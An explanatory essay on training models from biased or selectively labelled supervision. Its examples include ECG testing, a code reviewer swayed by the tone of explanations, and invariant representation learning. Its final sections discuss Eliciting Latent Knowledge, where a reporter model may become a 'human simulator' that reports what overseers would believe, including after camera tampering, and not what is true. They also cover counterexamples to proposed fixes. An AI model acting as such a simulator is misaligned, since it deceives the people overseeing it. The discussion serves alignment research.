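Whether a case gets a trusted label often depends on evidence that the team never recorded. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied this in heart medicine in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. Doctors can confirm certain blockages only with an invasive test, and they choose which patients get it. The researchers trained three models to predict, from an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), which tested patients would receive a stent or bypass operation within ten days. Among tested patients, the models ranked a treated patient above an untreated one 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they ranked a patient who had a major cardiovascular event within 30 days above one who didn't only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than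 chance.

Schubert and colleagues propose that doctors test patients with a normal-looking ECG mainly when something else worries them, such as symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal ECG therefore tends to accompany disease that the ECG can't show, and a model trained on those patients learns to treat a normal ECG as a sign of disease. In their simulation, selection for testing multiplied the odds of this hidden disease by about six for patients with the lowest-risk ECGs and didn't change them for patients with the highest-risk ones.

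The real-data comparison is imperfect because untested patients have no diagnosis and cardiovascular events can have other causes. But models trained only on kinds of heart attack that show up on an ECG kept a ranking accuracy of 68% to 71%, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, fell to 31%. This contrast is consistent with the proposed mechanism.

The same thing could distort a slope estimate in code review. Of the changes that pass the tests, 86% are correct when the explanation is confident and 73% when it is hesitant. If the reviewer's average scores for the two groups differ by 40 points, the slope is about one third, and the team should hide the explanation. Now suppose a specialist checks confident changes at random but chooses hesitant ones by hunch, checking 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the correct ones. Only 31% of the hesitant changes she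 checks are correct, so the apparent gap grows from 13 points to 55, the estimated slope rises to 1.4, and the team shows the explanation to its student. If she followed her hunches on the confident changes instead, explanations would look useless or misleading.

Some selection of this kind is unavoidable. Isley and colleagues note that employers usually learn how well somebody does a job only if they hired that person. One remedy is to choose a few hard changes at random, before anyone forms an impression of them, and have specialists examine them however much work that takes. Where decision-makers differ in how many cases they check, a team can also compare the results of those who check many with those who check few. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) credits this approach to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017).

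That study, on forecasting neurological outcomes, instead scores predictions against the outcome when it is known and against experts' guesses about what would have happened when it is uncertain, and it keeps the two results separate. A team could do the same with code that nobody can verify. Specialists who read the explanation would probably overstate its value, because it sways them too, while those who didn't read it would probably understate its value. Both sets of guesses together would give the team a rough range for that value.

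### Stating a range of assumptions

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* advises investigators to collect true labels for some cases where possible, even if there are too few to train on. Otherwise, it suggests simulating the truth under a wide range of plausible assumptions, as it did for the arrest records. The paper also urges particular caution with features that have no obvious direct bearing on the outcome. An explanation's tone is such a feature, unlike its account of what the code does.

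For changes that fail a single test, the team needs only one assumption, about how much more often those with confident explanations are correct. The reviewer's scores for the two groups differ by 60 points.

| Assumed true gap between confident and hesitant (points) | Gain from hiding the explanation |
|---|---|
| −10 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0 |
| 40 | −0.03 |
| 60 | −0.09 |

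If everyone on the team believes the gap is between 0 and 20 points, hiding the explanation is better throughout that range, so they don't need to agree on an exact figure. If their estimates run from 10 to 50 points, the assumptions don't settle which option is better, and the team has to buy trusted labels.

Li and Cai give a formula for such ranges that also works when the hidden evidence is richer than one cue. In its simplest form, the team assumes only an upper limit L on the information loss. The gain from hiding then lies within

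misfit ± 2√(L × misfit),

and without further assumptions no narrower range is possible. Hiding is therefore sure to help if the misfit is more than four times L. This test needs no trusted labels, because the team can measure the misfit from the two students' predictions. The limit L has to come from outside the data, for instance from a judgement about how much an explanation could possibly reveal once the test results are known.

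The misfit is 0.09 for the changes that fail a single test. If the team is sure that the information loss is at most 0.01, the gain is between 0.03 and 0.15. In the coin example, the misfit and the information loss are both 1, so the gain is between −1 and 3, and Li and Cai's two worlds have these two extreme values.

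## Is there a middle course between hiding and showing?

A team that has both students can combine their predictions instead of picking one student. It can set the weights using the same trusted labels it would use to check which student is closer to the truth.

### Trusting the supervisor part of the way

The full-view student predicts g and the restricted student predicts s, so g − s is what the explanation adds to the reviewer's score. The team can use only part of that difference and predict

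s + k(g − s).

At k = 0 this is the restricted student, and at k = 1 it is the full-view student's copy of the reviewer. The prediction misses the truth by (f − s) − k(g − s), so its mean squared error is

E[(f − s)²] − 2k E[(f − s)(g − s)] + k² E[(g − s)²].

The last average is the misfit. The middle one is the average covariance of f and g among changes with the same test results, which equals the within-view slope β times the misfit. Completing the square gives

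error = misfit × (k − β)² + a remainder that doesn't depend on k.

The best k is therefore the within-view slope, β. The error depends only on how far k is from β, so hiding (k = 0) and showing (k = 1) break even when β is one half.

In the linear example with b = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the truth is V + 0.3W, the full-view student predicts V + 0.8W and the restricted student predicts V. The slope is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The combined prediction adds 0.375 times the difference between the two students' predictions to the restricted student's prediction, which gives the true value, V + 0.3W. The mean squared error is 0.25 for the full-view student and 0.09 for the restricted student.

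The weight k needn't be precise, because any value between 0 and 2β gives a lower error than hiding the explanation. Averaging the two students' predictions (k = 0.5) gives an error of 0.01 in the linear example. The average's error is always lower than the mean of the two students' errors by a quarter of the misfit, and it is lower than either student's error when the slope β is between 0.25 and 0.75. A team with too few trusted labels to estimate the slope well could reasonably start with this average.

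The best weight on the difference between the students can be above 1 or below 0. If an explanation deserves a weight of 0.6 and the reviewer gives it 0.2, the slope is 3, and the team should triple the difference. If she takes evidence for an answer as evidence against it, the slope is negative, and the team should reverse the difference.

Partial weighting recovers only the information the explanation could add. It leaves in place the residual supervisor error that both students learn, which can lead to wrong verdicts. For the reviewer who marks a change "correct" whenever its explanation is confident, with tests that are right 80% of the time, the slope is 0.13. The restricted student estimates 56% for passing changes and 44% for failing ones, both too close to one half. Adding 13% of the difference between the two students' estimates lowers the estimate for a passing change with a hesitant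 explanation to 49% and raises the estimate for a failing change with a confident one to 51%. The squared error falls slightly, from 0.062 to 0.058, but the verdicts now follow the explanation in every case, and accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. The team first has to use trusted labels to correct the restricted student's estimates to 80% and 20%. Adding the same 13% of the original difference then gives the true rates, which are 86% and 73% for passing changes with confident and hesitant explanations, and 27% and 14% for failing ones.

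### Why one weight isn't enough

An explanation usually contains several cues, and the reviewer may handle some better than others. Suppose she correctly gives an explanation's content a weight of 0.6, but gives its tone 0.5 when it deserves none. The content and tone are independent of each other and of the tests. Showing both gives an error of 0.25, and hiding both gives 0.36. The best single weight for the whole explanation is 0.59, which discounts the content too much and the tone too little, and leaves an error of 0.15. Showing the content and hiding the tone leaves no error.

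To do this with trained networks, a team could add a third student that sees the tests and the content but not the tone. Call its prediction m. The combined prediction is then

s + k₁(m − s) + k₂(g − m),

where k₁ is the weight on what the content adds and k₂ the weight on what the tone adds. With enough training labels, the two differences are uncorrelated, so the team can estimate each weight separately in the same way as the single slope. Every extra weight requires another average from the trusted labels, however, and a small set of them won't support many. The best weight can also vary between kinds of change, as the slope did between easy and hard inputs.

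### Choosing what to hide piece by piece

If the best weight on a cue is close to zero, a team can leave that cue out. This suggests removing one piece of evidence at a time, checking whether the student improves, and keeping the removals that help.

The procedure can fail because the value of removing one piece of evidence depends on which others remain. In the arrest example from *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, living in a heavily policed neighbourhood may predict less crime among people with the same arrest record but slightly more crime in the whole population. A team that dropped the arrest record would therefore have to reconsider whether to include neighbourhood.

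Suppose a code reviewer reads explanations that each have a short summary and a longer description. The summary and the description each contain useful details that the other lacks, and she correctly gives each set of details a weight of 0.2. Both have the same confident or hesitant tone, which carries no information about the code, but she gives it a weight of 0.5.

| What the student sees besides the tests | Information loss | Reviewer error copied | Total error |
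|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and description | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Description only | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Summary only | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

Removing either part alone makes the student worse, because the student can read the tone from the other part. Removing both cuts the error by two thirds, but a team that tested one removal at a time would miss this.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose the summary and the description should each get a weight of 0.3 and have a correlation of 0.5, but the reviewer gives one of them 0.7 and the other −0.1. Hiding either one lowers the error from 0.16 to 0.11, but hiding both raises it to 0.27, because her two mistakes partly cancel when the parts agree, while the useful information in the two parts adds up.

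Testing every combination avoids these problems, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten pieces of evidence give 1,024 combinations, far too many to compare reliably with a small set of trusted labels. It is more practical to group pieces that carry the same misleading cue and test each group as a whole.

#### Showing the evidence in training and blanking it afterwards

Removing a cue also makes the supervisor's error harder to locate. Tan and colleagues point out that when a team removes a protected feature such as race from a model's input, the bias in the labels spreads among all the correlated features, so the team can no longer find it in one place and correct it. They suggest that the main benefit of leaving out such a feature is being able to claim, incorrectly, that the model is unbiased.

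A different compromise, based on their argument, is to let the student see the explanation during training and replace it with an average one at prediction time. In the linear example, the student learns V + 0.8W, and setting W to its average of zero leaves V. The error is then 0.09 however strongly the tests and the explanation are correlated. For a student that never saw the explanation, the error rises with the correlation, reaching 0.22 at a correlation of 0.9. For a single linear cue, replacing the cue with its average beats hiding it throughout whenever c is larger than b, which is also when hiding the cue beats showing it.

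This works only if the student can separate the effect of the tests from that of the explanation. When the two almost always go together, the student would need many labels to tell them apart, and a network could behave unpredictably on a combination it has never seen. Isley and colleagues discuss a related approach, marginalization, which averages out the attribute that causes the bias. They conclude that it removes some kinds of bias but can introduce others.

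### Choosing what to keep

A team can start by showing the student no evidence and add only what it has a reason to include, instead of searching for evidence to hide. Isley and colleagues present the rubric from their admissions study as an example of this approach. They think *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* gave no constructive method for choosing which features to remove, whereas experts' criteria show which ones to keep.

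For the code review, the criteria might include which functions the change touches, which inputs the explanation claims the change handles, and whether the AI updated the tests. An assistant model would extract these facts, and the student would never see the explanation's wording. This keeps much of the content and removes most of the tone, unless the tone also influences the assistant. Asking the assistant for facts that somebody can check against the code reduces this risk, but asking it to rate how convincing the explanation is would let the tone influence the student again.

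A list of criteria can also leave out information the student needs. In the admissions study, the student with only the embeddings probably used gender as a stand-in for something its input lacked. Isley and colleagues prove that this can happen in linear models even if the labels are perfectly fair. They offer it as another possible explanation for why an internal hiring algorithm at Amazon penalized résumés containing words such as "women's", which most people blamed on biased hiring records.

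Criteria should therefore work best where experts can say what makes an answer good. On hard inputs, the criteria may omit something that nobody has thought of.

### Learning a representation without the misleading attribute

If the team can name the attribute that misleads the supervisor but can't separate it from the rest of the input, it can train a network to build a representation that predicts the answer well and the attribute badly. In the code review, the attribute would be the tone of the explanation. Removing the attribute completely reduces accuracy, as the earlier example with equal approval rates showed. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much accuracy a representation must lose for each degree of removal.

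Any representation R can be described by two numbers, the information it has about the answer, I(Y;R), and the information it has about the attribute, I(W;R). The pairs that some representation can achieve form the feasible region.

The feasible region is convex, so a team with two representations can also reach any point on the straight line between them by using a weighted coin toss to choose one of the two for each input.

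Two points mark the ends of the useful part of the region's edge, which is called the frontier. For a yes-or-no answer and a yes-or-no attribute, and an input that determines both, a representation with no information about the attribute can have at most

H(Y) − Δ × H(W)

bits about the answer, where Δ is the difference in how often the answer is "yes" between the two values of the attribute. At the other end, a representation that keeps everything about the answer must have at least I(Y;W) bits about the attribute, because the answer itself reveals that much.

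Suppose a student could read the code well enough to determine whether any change is correct. Changes with confident explanations are correct 60% of the time and those with hesitant ones 40%, so Δ is 0.2. A representation that keeps the full bit of information about correctness has to reveal 0.029 bits about the tone. To remove those 0.029 bits, the student must give up 0.2 bits about correctness, about seven times as much.

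For numerical answers, Zhao and colleagues derive a formula for the whole frontier, which is exact when the features are normally distributed. If the answer and the attribute have a correlation of 0.5, a representation that predicts nothing about the attribute can explain at most 75% of the variance in the answer. A representation that explains all of the answer's variance must explain 25% of the attribute's. The frontier curves between these ends, so a compromise does better than the coin toss. By their formula, a representation that explains 6% of the attribute's variance can explain 93% of the answer's.

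They then compared four methods with the frontier on 1994 US census data, where the task was to predict whether somebody earned at least $50,000 a year while removing information about gender. An ordinary neural network kept 0.216 bits about income and 0.092 about gender. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns to prevent a second model from recovering gender, kept 0.202 and 0.068. Both did better on each measure than two simpler linear methods, but all four fell well short of the frontier. According to the formula, a representation with no information about gender could keep 0.628 bits about income. That figure assumes that the census answers determine income exactly, which they surely don't, so probably no method could close the whole gap.

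A team can use a frontier to measure how far its method is from the best one, but the frontier doesn't supply the best method. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, derive a formula for the representation itself. This representation is near-optimal within a broad family of functions if it is approximately normally distributed. A single setting controls how much weight the method puts on removing the attribute.

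They also show why adversarial training can leave the attribute in place. In one of their tests, part of the input is the cosine of a random number and part of the attribute is the sine of the same number. The cosine reveals the size of the sine but not its sign. An opponent scored by squared error therefore does best by guessing zero every time, and the training removes nothing. In the code review, a representation trained this way could still reveal how extreme the tone of an explanation is. If the reviewer is put off by any unusual tone, whether too confident or too hesitant, the student could learn that error.

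All these methods need labels to determine what to keep. If a team has only the reviewer's scores, the representation would lose the named attribute but keep whatever else predicts her scores, including any other mistakes she makes.

### Limiting what a reporter can read

In 2022, researchers proposed several versions of this idea for a harder case, in which the evidence to hide is inside another model. In the vault example from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a reporter reads the internal variables of a second model, the predictor. A reporter that acts as a direct translator needs the variables that represent what is happening in the vault, while one that acts as a human simulator needs only the predicted camera footage. If a team could hide everything that reveals what a person would conclude from the footage, the human simulator could not produce its answers.

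Here the aim is to make imitation harder than honest translation, not to average out mistakes, because the labels may be flawless. *ELK prize results* reports on a contest for such methods, held in January and February 2022 by the Alignment Research Center, the group behind *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The contest received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions. For each family of proposals, the report describes a counterexample where the training would still produce a human simulator or no useful reporter at all.

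One proposal is to let the reporter choose a few of the predictor's internal variables to read. Training would penalize the reporter for each variable it reads, or for reading variables from which another model could reconstruct the footage. A counterexample, adapted from an earlier one by Christiano and colleagues, involves a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has worked out the tampering, it can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter that stops as soon as it knows what people will believe reads fewer variables than an honest one, so the penalty favours the wrong reporter on inputs like this.

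The team could assign each question a small, fixed set of variables in advance, so that the reporter can't pick the ones that make imitation easy. But the predictor may not store a given fact in a fixed place. It might keep a list of statements about the world in its own language, ordered by when it detected each fact. A reporter confined to a few fixed positions could lose so much information that it "might be at a complete loss to answer most questions". To avoid this, the team would have to let the reporter choose its variables, and it could once again pick the ones that make imitation easy.

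One middle course is to train many reporters, each on a different random subset of the variables, and hope that some subsets allow translation but not imitation. This fails if imitation needs far fewer variables than translation. Suppose each variable has a one-half chance of being in a subset, an honest answer needs ten particular variables, and imitation needs only one of ten others. About one subset in 1,000 then allows an honest answer, and all but about one in 1,000 of those also allow imitation. A team would have to train about a million reporters to get one that could answer only by translating, and would still have to identify it. Choosing the subsets more cleverly might improve the odds, but the Alignment Research Center considers the resulting method vulnerable to the same counterexamples.

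One middle course is to compress the predictor's state. Another model would turn the predictor's variables into a summary that is good enough to answer many questions but can't be used to reconstruct the footage. This can fail because the compressor can work out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and store only the answers that person would give. Such a summary is very short and reveals nothing about the footage beyond those answers, so it passes both tests, but it includes every mistake the person would make.

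A simpler proposal, randomly masking parts of the input, comes closest to the restricted student. The worry is that the model could still be a human simulator, one that accounts for its uncertainty about the hidden parts and gives the answer a person would most probably give. A restricted student does much the same when it averages the reviewer's scores over the explanations it can't see. Averaging helps when her errors cancel, but they don't cancel when someone has tampered with the camera so that every observer is fooled.

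#### How much the counterexamples assume

Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails, even if the case is unlikely. They do this because a method that works for AI systems at a human level might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to replace it. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail with a real predictor.

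Some of them also assume more than others. Those for random samples and masked inputs assume that imitating people is much simpler than translating, which might be true of a very large predictor but not necessarily of a small one. The one for fixed variables assumes only that a predictor has no stable place for each fact. The one for compression assumes the most. The simplest compressor would have to check every possible world to find the best encoding, and the Alignment Research Center isn't sure that any computationally practical shortcut exists. It calls this an additional pessimistic assumption and expects that in practice the best compressor would translate in some places and imitate in others.

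A team could test part of this on an actual model by training a reporter on a fixed set of variables. If the reporter can't answer even the questions that people can check, the information loss is obvious. Imitation is much harder to detect, because a human simulator and a direct translator give the same answers to every question that people can judge correctly.
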